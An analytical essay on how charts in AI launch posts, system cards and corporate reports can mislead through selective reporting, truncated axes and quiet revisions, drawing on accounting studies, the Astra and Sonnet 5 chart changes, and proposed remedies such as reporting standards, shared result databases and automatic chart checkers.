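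In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes a later wave of alarm over METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Some people said the model had "broken" the graph because METR had run out of hard enough tasks. Marcus answers that this is true only at a 50% success rate, and that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room to measure the model at 80% or 95%.

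METR is partly to blame, though. Witkin quotes METR's summary of the 2025 paper, in which METR predicts agents that can "independently complete" software tasks that take humans days or weeks. That sentence doesn't mention the 50% success rate, so it could easily give readers the idea that the horizon is how long a model can work alone.

The evidence supports the graph's overall trend better than its ranking of individual models. Models have been completing much longer software tasks every year, and according to METR's note, the slope is the most important result. The data don't support comparisons between neighbouring dots or conclusions about how well a model would do office work.

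Extending the line into the future is risky too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such extrapolations with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. But the long horizons were estimated from a general capability index, and that conversion may account for part of the gap.

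In November 2026 METR published a new version of its time horizon plot, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But a reader who sees only the rising line will miss that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

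### What people remember from a chart

METR could correct some of these misreadings in the title of its graph, since titles strongly affect what people take from a chart. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, showed people charts whose titles favoured one side of an argument. People took opposite main messages from the same chart depending on its title, but the titles did not significantly affect their attitudes to the issue.

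In a second paper, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (2019), the same researchers used titles that matched the charts less well, including some that contradicted them. The message people later recalled agreed with the title more often than with the chart. More people noticed bias when the title contradicted the chart than when it stressed a less prominent part of the data, but most still considered the charts impartial.

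These charts were about politically controversial subjects, and a specialist reading a system card may be more careful. But the results suggest that if the imaginary company put "Model B is safer" above its jailbreak bars, some readers would remember B as safer, even though its bar shows more failures. They also suggest that putting "Half of attempts succeed, software tasks only" in the title of METR's graph would work better than putting it in a note on another page.

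### Summaries in medicine and at NASA

Medical journals have been condensing research into pictures for longer, and many publish visual abstracts, which summarise a study in a single image for people to share online. *Reporting characteristics of journal infographics* (Ferreira et al., 2022) examined 129 visual abstracts and similar images. About four in five described the people in the study, but only about a quarter described them well enough for a reader to understand who they were without the paper. Only 2% acknowledged any risk of bias in the research.

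A clinical trial's main outcome is usually a benefit, so a graphic with room for only one result will tend to show the benefit and leave out the harms. An AI launch chart can have the same gap if it shows that a model refuses more harmful requests but omits how many harmless ones it now refuses.

A picture isn't necessarily the easiest summary to understand, either. Bredbenner and Simon (2019) compared four ways of summarising research and found that video abstracts and plain language summaries were more effective than graphical abstracts and published abstracts.

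When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage and presented their findings to NASA managers on slides. The title of one slide suggested that the test data left a margin of safety. Small type near the bottom gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches, so the piece that hit the wing was about 640 times larger than those tested. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven people on board died.

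In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on Edward Tufte's analysis of this slide. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It criticised NASA's widespread use of briefing slides in place of technical papers.

The slides were only part of the problem, because managers also turned down requests for images of the wing in orbit, which might have revealed the damage. The slide did contain the crucial fact, so if the managers missed it, that was probably because of its position and the reassuring title. Readers may likewise miss a caveat that a publisher puts in small type under a confident headline.

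### When the reader is an AI model

People increasingly use AI models to interpret charts, and a model summarising a system card may have to read dozens. Researchers have tested how well models interpret misleading charts.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, charted 800 datasets twice, once normally and once with a misleading design. They asked ten models a neutral question about each chart, such as how much two bars differed, to be answered on a seven-point scale, and didn't hint that the chart might mislead. Both versions showed the same data, so if a model's answers differed, the design must have influenced them. Answers shifted for all ten models when an axis was upside down, for nine when proportions were distorted, and for seven when an axis was truncated. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, detecting the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 charts.

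*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) reports that nineteen models averaged 26.4% accuracy on questions about 143 misleading charts, where random guessing would have scored 25.6%. The models scored about 24 points higher on charts that were not misleading. People also do badly on such tests, but they make different mistakes. In one collection, people correctly answered only 16% of questions about charts with two vertical axes, compared with 35.5% for the models in Tonglet and colleagues' tests. On charts that showed quantities as areas, people got over 90% right and the models 7%. A model's summary can therefore contain an error that its user would not have made.

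Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and made them act on what they read. Each of the 140 tasks takes place on an imitation work website. The model opens a dashboard with a chart, makes a decision, such as which region should get priority, and submits a form. Each task has two versions that differ only in the chart. One of the wrong options on the form is the one a reader deceived by the misleading chart would choose.

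The 13 models succeeded on an average of 77.4% of tasks with honest charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. Opus 4.8 had the best score with misleading charts, but its score still fell from 85.0% to 54.3%. When a model solved the honest version of a task but failed the misleading one, it chose the option that matched the deception in 89% of cases. The models were evidently drawing the wrong conclusion from the chart, since random confusion would have spread their errors more widely.

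The test probably overstates the risk for someone who gives a model a whole system card, because the model can also read the text around the figures. It better reflects what happens when the model gets only a screenshot.

Warning the models helped little. Li and colleagues added a general warning to the prompts of six models, and the success rate on misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. With more detailed instructions for verifying charts, one GPT-5.4 agent completed 60 tasks successfully, up from 57.

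A table can help much more when the model doesn't also see the chart. Tonglet and colleagues had three medium-sized models extract the numbers from each misleading chart, then gave the resulting table to a text-only model. Accuracy rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points. Giving the original models both the table and the image produced no comparable gain, because they tended to rely on the image. The text-only method also lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points on charts that weren't misleading, because of errors in extracting the numbers.

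A publisher could avoid the extraction errors by supplying the data table. Neither group tested this, but it should work at least as well as a table that a model reconstructs. The user might still need to remove the figure or tell the model to answer from the table. A table also fixes only problems with how the data are drawn, so a table of the imaginary company's three favourable tests would be as selective as the chart.

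### The case for pictures

Defenders of charts can reply that most people would read nothing without pictures, and the METR graph is good evidence for this. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told The Indian Express that it has spread beyond the Silicon Valley AI community to broader audiences. Few of those people would have opened a paper about logistic curves. The graph also shows six years of growth at a glance, which a table of 26 horizons would not.

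In a more direct test from medicine, Ibrahim and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Abstracts to Disseminate Research on Social Media*, posted the same surgical papers on Twitter both with a visual abstract and with only the title. The posts with a visual abstract appeared on people's screens nearly eight times as often and brought almost three times as many visits to the articles.

The image's audience grew much faster than the article's. The share of views that led to a visit fell by about two-thirds, so most of the added viewers saw only the image. If the same holds for AI results, most people who see a chart will miss a caveat that appears only in the system card. METR's caveat would fit on one line inside its chart: "Software tasks, 50% success; Opus 4.5: 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min".

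## Do publishers choose charts that favour them?

A company that leaves a caveat out of a chart may be saving space or hiding a weakness. Researchers can seldom tell which from one chart, but with many charts they can test whether the distortions favour the publisher more often than they would through chance or carelessness.

### What would count as evidence

If chart mistakes come only from carelessness, the simplest assumption is that about half favour the publisher and half make it look worse. To detect a bias, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether each mistake favours the publisher, and enough mistakes to rule out chance. If 60% of mistakes favoured the publisher, the researcher would need nearly 200 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split.

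A single launch contains too few chart errors to show whether the publisher favours itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream had two slides with inaccurate charts, and one of them made the model look more deceptive than it was. Even if both had flattered the model, they would have been weak evidence of bias, because two random mistakes would both favour the company a quarter of the time.

Selective reporting is harder to measure than bad drawing, because the researcher also needs the results that the company left out. A new model usually beats its predecessor on most tests, so a launch post full of improvements may be accurate. Suppose a system card covers 40 tests, the new model did better on 34 of them, and the launch post shows ten, all improvements. A company that chose its ten tests at random would show only improvements about 15% of the time. Three launches in a row like this would happen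 by chance less than 0.4% of the time, which would be much more suspicious.

### Graphs of company profits

Accounting researchers have studied this question for decades. They have an advantage over anyone studying AI because a company's annual report contains its accounts, including sales and profits, whether or not the company graphs them. Researchers can therefore see which results it chose to graph.

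*The use and abuse of graphs in annual reports* (Beattie and Jones, 1992) examined the 1989 reports of 240 large UK companies. Of these companies, 65% graphed at least one key financial measure, and those with good results were significantly more likely to use financial graphs. About 30% of these graphs were materially distorted, exaggerating the underlying numbers by an average of 10.7%. *Information design and manipulation* (Beattie and Jones, 1994) adds that the companies were three times more likely to include graphs that exaggerated favourable trends in key measures than graphs that understated them.

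Successful companies may differ from unsuccessful ones in other ways, such as having more money to spend on design. Beattie and Jones (2000), in *Changing graph use in corporate annual reports*, partly addressed this problem by following 137 top UK companies from 1988 to 1992. They found that individual companies were more likely to graph key financial measures when they performed well, and that the same pattern held across the whole group. This is their most persuasive result, because a company with a fixed house style would graph its profits in bad years too.

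Beattie and Jones repeated their study using the 1991 reports of the top 100 companies on the Australian stock exchange. *Australian financial graphs* reports that companies were again more likely to use graphs when their performance was favourable, and that 34% of the key financial graphs were materially distorted.

The largest of these studies is *Impression management in annual reports of the largest European companies* (Falschlunger, Eisl and colleagues, 2015), which covers 4,683 graphs published by 50 companies over seven years. Each year, around 30% of the graphs were distorted, and graphs were much more likely to exaggerate positive trends than to understate them. Of the graphs that covered more than five years, 86% showed favourable trends.

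Falschlunger and colleagues conclude that companies distort graphs on purpose, but these counts can't establish that. Europe's largest companies have usually grown, so their long-run graphs would tend to point upwards anyway. A designer who starts every axis above zero out of habit will also exaggerate positive trends without intending to flatter anyone.

### Graphs of emissions and accidents

Sustainability reports, in which companies describe their effects on society and the environment, resemble AI safety reports more closely. Companies published the reports in these studies voluntarily, and the graphs cover topics such as emissions, workplace safety and waste.

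Cho, Michelon and Patten, in *Enhancement and Obfuscation Through the Use of Graphs in Sustainability Reports*, collected 120 reports for 2006 from large companies in six countries. They kept the 1,634 graphs that showed more than one year. They classed each trend as favourable or unfavourable by its meaning, so a rise in recycling counted as favourable and a rise in greenhouse gas emissions as unfavourable.

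To measure distortion, they compared the height of the last bar with the height it should have had:

relative graph discrepancy = (drawn height − correct height) ÷ correct height

The correct height of the last bar is the height of the first bar multiplied by the last value and divided by the first value. In the imaginary company's jailbreak chart, with an axis starting at 18%, the bars for 20% and 26% are 2 and 8 units tall. The second should be 2.6 units tall, so the discrepancy is 208%. Cho and colleagues counted any discrepancy beyond 2.5% in either direction as material. This standard is strict, since the same chart would fail it even if the axis started at 2%.

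A distortion counted as favourable if it overstated good news or understated bad news. The jailbreak chart would count as unfavourable, because it makes the company's bad result look worse.

| What Cho and colleagues counted | Favourable to the company | Unfavourable or neutral | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in all graphs | 1,152 | 482 | 70.5% |
| Material distortions | 346 | 226 | 60.5% |
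| Smaller distortions, or none | 535 | 521 | 50.7% |

The small errors split almost evenly, as you would expect from careless drawing, but the large ones more often favoured the company. The statistical test behind this result overstates the certainty because it treats every graph as independent, although one design team may have drawn all the graphs in a report. But even with only 120 independent graphs, one per company, a share of 60.5% would be unlikely if the true split were even (p is about 0.02).

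Cho and colleagues interpret the 60.5% as evidence that companies obscure bad news, but a mixture of habitual truncation and random error could also fully explain it. A truncated axis exaggerates any trend, good or bad. About 70% of the graphs showed good news, so designers who truncated axes regardless of the trend's direction would exaggerate good news about 70% of the time, which is more than the actual share.

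To decide between the explanations, we would need to know whether the companies exaggerated unfavourable trends less often than favourable ones. Cho and colleagues count trends and distortions in separate tables, so readers can't check. Either way, the companies' graphs give too favourable a picture on average, but under the innocent explanation the bias comes from the choice of what to graph.

That choice is hard to judge too. Cho and colleagues point out that the 70.5% figure doesn't prove the companies misrepresented anything, because the study had no uniform measure of their actual performance to compare it with. If the companies had improved on 70% of everything they measured, the graphs would be a fair sample.

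*Impression management in sustainability reports* (Cho, Michelon and Patten, 2012) compared graphs from 77 US companies with measures of the companies' performance. Companies with worse social performance had more flattering graphs of social matters. This is consistent with companies using graphs to cover up weaknesses. If the graphs simply reflected good results, the companies with better performance would have had the more flattering ones. But the study found no significant relation between environmental performance and the graphs of environmental matters, so it only partly supports the idea that companies were covering up weaknesses.

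### What carries over to AI reports

Like the companies in these studies, an AI developer measures its own conduct, decides which results to graph, and benefits if readers like what they see. Annual reports from several countries tend to use charts that favour the company, and AI companies probably do the same. The bias probably also takes a similar form. In Cho and colleagues' data, the choice of what to graph favoured the companies more than the drawing did, and nearly 40% of the material distortions made the company look worse. Checking which results were graphed is therefore likely to reveal more bias than checking whether the bars are the right height.

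These percentages don't apply to AI launch charts. Most of the company graphs show one organisation over several years, while a launch chart compares a new model with older ones and rivals. New models are supposed to be better, so a launch post shouldn't be expected to split evenly between good and bad news. The tests also change from one release to the next, which makes a missing result harder to notice than a missing profit graph. A system card is less useful as a full record than a set of accounts, because the developer chooses its contents too.

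AI developers also face readers who are more able and more motivated to complain. Rivals' employees know the benchmarks, and one at OpenAI objected to xAI's Grok 3 chart. Such scrutiny may discourage misleading comparisons between companies. It probably has less effect on a developer's comparisons with its own older models, because these don't make a competitor look worse.

Outside rules may also affect how often companies distort graphs. Cho and colleagues found material distortions in 24.6% of graphs from UK and US companies, 36.7% from French and German companies, and 40.8% from Italian and Spanish companies. They had predicted this order from the strength of investor protection and law enforcement in those countries. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covers only six countries, which differ in many other ways.

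### Changes to the Astra launch post

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is a rare case where outsiders can see earlier versions of the numbers. The company published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini reconstructed the changes from archived copies and from a draft that OpenAI had given journalists in advance.

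| Test | First figures | Changed to | By the evening of 4 September | Did the first change favour Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% | Astra 2%, Sol 9.4% | Astra 4.2%, Sol 12.2% | Yes, as a ratio |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 87.8%, Sol 83% | Fable 5.1 78%, Sol 80.5% | Both 83% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra 98.6% (press draft) | Astra 99.99% | No further change reported | Yes |
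| Coding | Astra 57.7% | Astra 57.9% | No further change reported | Yes |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | Sol 5.5% | Sol 11.5% | OpenAI considering a return to 5.5% | No |
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 56.6%, Opus 5 54.5% | Fable 5.1 58.1%, Opus 5 56.4% | No further change reported | No |

Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are Anthropic's models. Four of the six changes favoured Astra. If each change had been equally likely to favour or disfavour Astra, at least four would have favoured it about a third of the time, so the count is no evidence of bias. By the following evening, OpenAI had fully reversed one of the four and partly reversed another.

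The hallucination figures attracted the most attention because Astra's rate halved. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra in the first version and 4.7 times as often in the second, though the gap between their rates shrank slightly, from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points. The two rates fell together and later rose together, which suggests that OpenAI changed how it ran or graded the test rather than picked a lucky run for Astra. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the company preferred the second version for a while.

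The mathematics scores all fit a test of 41 questions. If that was the length, Fable 5.1 went from 36 right answers to 32 and then 34, and Sol went from 34 to 33 and back to 34. Two runs of the same model could plausibly differ by that much. Readers couldn't tell from the chart that Fable's drop of nearly ten points might be only four questions. OpenAI may also have switched its source for Fable's scores, since Forlini notes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards.

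The ARC-AGI-3 change is consistent with the post's stated rule of reporting the best score at any effort level, though that rule is convenient for OpenAI. The draft's 98.6% matches Astra's score at maximum reasoning effort with the harness that uses OpenAI's settings, but Astra's best score was 99.9%, at high effort. Forlini gives the figure in the live post as 99.99%, but OpenAI's results table has 99.9%, so the extra digit may be a slip.

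OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Different research teams produce the scores and send them to a central team, which makes last-minute confusion believable. The company's account of the withdrawn post is less reassuring. It first blamed a fault in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures were unrelated.

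Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility that OpenAI had rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also complained that the system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the difference between rates of 4.2% and 2% is just noise. With 100 items, the rates would mean about four failures and two, a difference that a second run could easily produce. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100, a difference that noise would be unlikely to explain.

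Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said the model version, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But he would like companies that revise a score to report what changed about the test.

The archived copies show what OpenAI changed and roughly when, but not why, or whether anyone at the company noticed which changes helped Astra. Evidence of that usually has to come from inside a company. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

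### A new cost chart for Sonnet 5

Anthropic published its launch post for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and replaced a chart in it the same day. The chart plots scores on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for information, against the cost of running the model. It compares Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and the larger Opus 4.8 at different levels of reasoning effort.

In a dated note at the bottom of the post, Anthropic says the first chart understated Sonnet 5's performance because it used a simpler method than the company's standard one for search tests. The new chart uses the method described in the system card. This method gives the model a budget of 10 million tokens, condenses long conversations, and lets the model call its tools by writing code. Anthropic also changed the text around the chart.

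The revision made Sonnet 5 look considerably better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) reports that the corrected chart puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.8 and further ahead of Sonnet 4.6 than the original did. The article does not settle whether Sonnet 5 is the better deal if it needs more tokens to finish a task, which a cost chart should help customers decide.

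In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, software developer Schmalbach accepts that the new method may be better but argues that, if so, Anthropic should never have published the first chart. He points out that the cost axis used to end at around $10 and now ends at $50, so the chart that showed Sonnet 5 trailing Opus now shows that it can catch up if customers spend enough. He wanted Anthropic to publish both charts, the data behind each, the exact difference in method and a timestamped correction.

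The longer axis is consistent with Anthropic's explanation. At Sonnet 5's launch prices, 10 million tokens would cost $20 if the model only read them and $100 if it wrote them all. If the axis shows the cost per task, a larger token budget would lengthen it. Anthropic's stronger defence is its claim that the system card already used this method, which anyone who saved the card on launch day can check. If that is true, the company changed the chart to match its own report rather than inventing a method after seeing a poor result.

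Schmalbach is still right about the missing chart. Anthropic published a dated explanation, which is more than Forlini describes OpenAI doing for Astra. But without the old data, readers can't work out how much each change in method contributed. The note also doesn't make clear whether Anthropic reran all three models or only replaced Sonnet 5's results. Giving only the new model a larger budget would have made the comparison unfair.

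The same post contains some evidence that Anthropic doesn't choose charts only to promote itself. It included a chart of misaligned behaviour in which Sonnet 5 does worse than Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, and said so in the text. This admission carried fairly little risk, because both of the better models are also Anthropic's, but the company could have reported the result only in the system card.

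### When staff check bad news harder

A publisher can end up with flattering charts even if its staff make honest mistakes and correct the ones they find. People tend to look harder for errors when a result disappoints them, so staff will probably recheck the data if a chart makes the new model look weak, but may publish a flattering chart without rechecking.

Suppose a company's staff make 20 mistakes in its charts, ten in its favour and ten against it. They find and correct eight of the mistakes against it but only three of those in its favour. The published charts then contain nine mistakes, seven of which (78%) favour the company, even though nobody lied and every correction made a chart more accurate.

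Anthropic's explanation of the Sonnet 5 correction may be entirely true, but the company might still have been slower to notice a method that overstated the model's performance than one that understated it. One correction can't show whether this happened. Finding out would require a list of Anthropic's corrections in both directions and the errors it missed.

Some published mistakes make the publisher look worse, such as the "dishonesty rate" of 80% in the Mythos Preview system card. A few such cases could occur whether mistakes overall tend to favour publishers or make them look worse.

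### Comparing launch posts with system cards

The studies of company reports suggest how to look for bias in AI reports. A researcher would collect launch posts from several developers over several releases and match each with its system card. For every test in the card, the researcher would record whether the new model did better or worse than its predecessor, and whether the post included the result. If the model improved on 80% of the tests in the card but on 98% of those in the post, the researcher could use the difference to measure selection without assuming that good and bad results are equally common.

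The researcher should also compare how developers draw improvements and declines. Habit is a good explanation if they start the axis above zero equally often for both, but a poor one if they do it mainly for improvements. Archived copies would allow the same comparison for corrections.

The imaginary company's launch post would stand out in such an audit. Model B improved on three of the six tests in the card, and the post shows exactly those three. A random choice of three tests would produce this result one time in 20, so a single launch is not enough to show that the company favoured itself. If five launches in a row followed the same pattern, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in three million.

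Even a large audit would only compare the card with the post. If a developer ran a seventh test, disliked the result and left it out of both documents, the audit would miss it.

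## Which checks would catch which fault

Comparing launch posts with system cards would show which results a developer left out of the post, but it would not reveal a truncated axis, a change of harness or a deleted error bar. Other remedies would miss some faults too. The table shows which of the four faults each remedy would catch, assuming it is applied properly.

| Remedy | Selection | Merging | Scale | Simplification |
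|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Rarely | Partly | No | Yes |
| Shared database of results | Partly | Yes | Yes, for readers who use the numbers | Partly |
| Data table beside the figure | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| List of every test run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Headline charts fixed in advance | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Dated corrections that keep the old figure | Partly | Partly | No | No |
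| Automatic checker that sees only the image | No | Partly | Often | Partly |

Laws are not in the table because they can punish a fault but don't find it.

### A checklist for reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting on benchmarks that test whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria range from the number of test items to how the developer interpreted the results. A reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders, so no single test has to meet all 28.

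STREAM is strongest against simplification. For full credit, a developer has to give an interval for each score, the number of runs behind it, and the number of items in the test. It also has to state which safeguards were on and how the testers prompted the model. It must report the results from any other important conditions it tried, such as different safeguards or tools, or say that it tried none.

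The developer also has to choose a suitable summary of its runs, usually the mean, the maximum or both, and justify the choice. McCaslin and colleagues note that the maximum usually reveals the most concerning output, which matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. In an invented example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs but reaches 68.8% in its best. If the developer had set its danger line at 60%, the model would fall below it on a chart of the mean but above it on a chart of the best run. No criterion requires the developer to lead with the more worrying number. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers need to know how many runs there were to interpret it.

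None of STREAM's criteria concerns chart axes. A developer can get full credit for clearly labelled scores in a graph, even if the bars start at 70%. STREAM also does little to catch selective reporting, because reviewers apply most of the criteria to each test in the report. The imaginary company could document its three favourable tests perfectly and never mention the other three. One criterion gives full credit only if the developer describes other important evidence behind its conclusion, but the developer decides what is important.

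Several of the same researchers then applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria in their comparison were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report included an example question or specified which results would have changed its conclusion. The reporting on individual tests was weaker than the combined figure of 16 suggests. For any single test, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than five of 19 applicable criteria.

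Reed and colleagues redrew a chart in which Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see an improvement but not whether it was worrying. Their version adds human experts' scores, and it shows that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered a harder version of one of those tests.

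In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The report's chart hid an increase in a dangerous capability, probably because the easier version had reached its ceiling. The designers published their recommended method after the report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a note that a harder version existed would have warned readers not to conclude that the two models were equally capable.

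Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all from companies that already published a lot, and admit that scoring them took some judgment. They say reports seem to have become more detailed over time.

### A common record of results

A standard like STREAM improves one report at a time. Two related projects from 2026 collect results from many sources, so people can compare them without relying on anyone's chart.

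Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a file format and a public database for test results. Each record states:

- who ran the test, and whether they developed the model
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
- the settings, such as the limit on the length of answers
- the scores, with their range and uncertainty and whether lower is better
- optionally, the prompt, answer and score for every item

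The optional item-level file is particularly useful because outsiders could use it to calculate the paired margin of error between two models, which they can't get from a chart.

In May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks and held more than 200,000 results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of results at about 230,000 and points out that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

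The format works well against merging because it separates numbers that share a name. One example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, where lower is better. It is calculated as

perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ number of units)

The units can be words or tokens, and researchers don't always say which. For Llama-2-7B, the same loss on the same text gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A chart comparing one model's per-token figure with another's per-word figure would show a difference even if the models were identical.

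Item-level records can also expose a bad score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared the answers with those on an official leaderboard. On one reasoning test, the leaderboard's answers from a model called Pythia were blank, so it scored zero. In the rerun, it gave real answers and scored a little above zero. A chart would show the same zero whether a model's answers were all wrong or all missing.

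The database can't include details that nobody recorded. Averaged across its 31 source formats, only 30% of records give the number of samples used to estimate the uncertainty, and 23% give the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

The second project, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), shows readers these gaps. It combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and the models. For each result, its site shows whether somebody could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. According to the project's web page, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* (EvalEval Coalition), a cell stays empty if the developer publishes no score, and developers' results always appear separately from outsiders' results.

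An empty cell in the table can reveal selective reporting. Suppose the imaginary company published model A's jailbreak rate last year but omits model B's this year. The table would show 20% for A and a blank for B, and readers could ask why. But if the company had never published a jailbreak result and no outsider had run the test, the table might have no jailbreak column, so there would be no empty cell to notice.

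The findings so far are discouraging. Ghosh and colleagues looked at about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one detail needed to rerun the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Benchmarks with a link to a plan registered in advance | 0% |

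On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average. Results for agents never included the limits on a run, such as the maximum number of steps. A limit of this kind lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score in OpenAI's launch table for Astra.

Some of these gaps may exist only in the database, since a setting that appears in a system card may not have been entered there. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. The site uses this threshold for every test and ignores sampling error, so some of the differences on small tests will be due to chance.

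### Tables, lists and advance plans

Publishers could start improving their charts by putting a small data table beside each figure. If the table gives the number of failures and items, readers can redraw a truncated chart or calculate a simple margin of error. A column for the test setting would also help with merging. This information should be in a column rather than a footnote, because many readers missed the footnote about the harness in OpenAI's Astra table.

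A data table can't reveal selection if it covers only the tests in the chart. To catch it, readers need a list of every test the company ran on the model, including those whose results it doesn't publish. One line per test would be enough, with its name, the number of items, and a reason if the result is missing, so a list of 40 tests would fit on a page or two. The imaginary company could still chart three tests, but readers of the list would see that it had run three others.

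Two problems remain. The first is deciding what counts as a test, since engineers run many quick checks during training and nobody wants a list of them all. A workable rule would cover every test on the released version or on a version the company seriously considered releasing. The second is that outsiders can't tell whether a company's list is complete, so somebody independent would have to compare it with the company's test logs.

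A company could also choose its headline charts before it sees the results. In the earlier example of 12 tests, this cut the chance that a model that was no safer would show four wins from 93% to 6%. Before testing begins, the company could give an outside body a plan that lists the tests, comparison models, test settings and axes. Similarly, to get full credit on one STREAM criterion, a developer must say whether it registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change its conclusion.

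The outside body would need to check when the company chose which results to show, because a company that has already tested an unfinished version of the model has a good idea of which results will flatter the final one. The company might also pick tests it always wins. A rule that each launch post must repeat the tests in the previous one would make this harder. In the invented data, model A failed on 20% of jailbreaks and its predecessor on 22%, so the company would probably have shown jailbreak results when it launched A. Under the rule, it would then have had to show B's 26% failure rate too.

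Tests become less useful over time, so the rule would need an exception. A company could drop a test if it gave its reason before it had the new model's result.

### Corrections that keep the old figure

When a publisher replaces a chart, readers may need both versions to judge the change. Every Eval Ever sensibly bars anyone from altering a record after its database has accepted it, and maintainers fix errors with a separate correction or retraction. For example, the database keeps two scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the MMLU exam, 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, and readers who saw only one wouldn't learn how much the harness could matter.

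The same rule would suit launch posts. A correction notice would include the date and both the old and new charts, explain what had changed in the test, and state whether the publisher had rerun every model or only its own. Anthropic's note on the Sonnet 5 chart included a date and an explanation but not the old data.

Keeping the old figure helps against selection because a publisher can't quietly swap a disappointing run for a better one. It also helps against merging, if the correction notice shows that only one model got a new test setting. But somebody has to spot the error first. The "dishonesty rate" label was still in the Mythos Preview card after at least one round of corrections. People who have only a screenshot also won't see the notice, though with a version date inside the image they could at least check which version they have.

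### Automatic checkers

Software can check charts faster than people can, and *Is this chart lying to me?* measures how well it finds faults. The researchers collected 2,604 real charts, mostly from websites where people post bad graphics, and labelled them for 12 kinds of fault, including truncated and inverted axes, two vertical axes, and bars that don't match their numbers. About 69% of the charts have at least one fault. The researchers also generated 57,665 artificial charts, for which they had the underlying data.

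The table gives results on the real charts for two AI models from 2025, a rule-based checker and a purpose-built classifier.

| Checker | Right about whether the chart misleads | Share of misleading charts it caught | Named exactly the right faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 90.1% | 58.8% |
| Best trained classifier | 72.8% | 92.0% | 12.3% |
| Rule-based checker | 36.5% | 20.4% | 6.6% |

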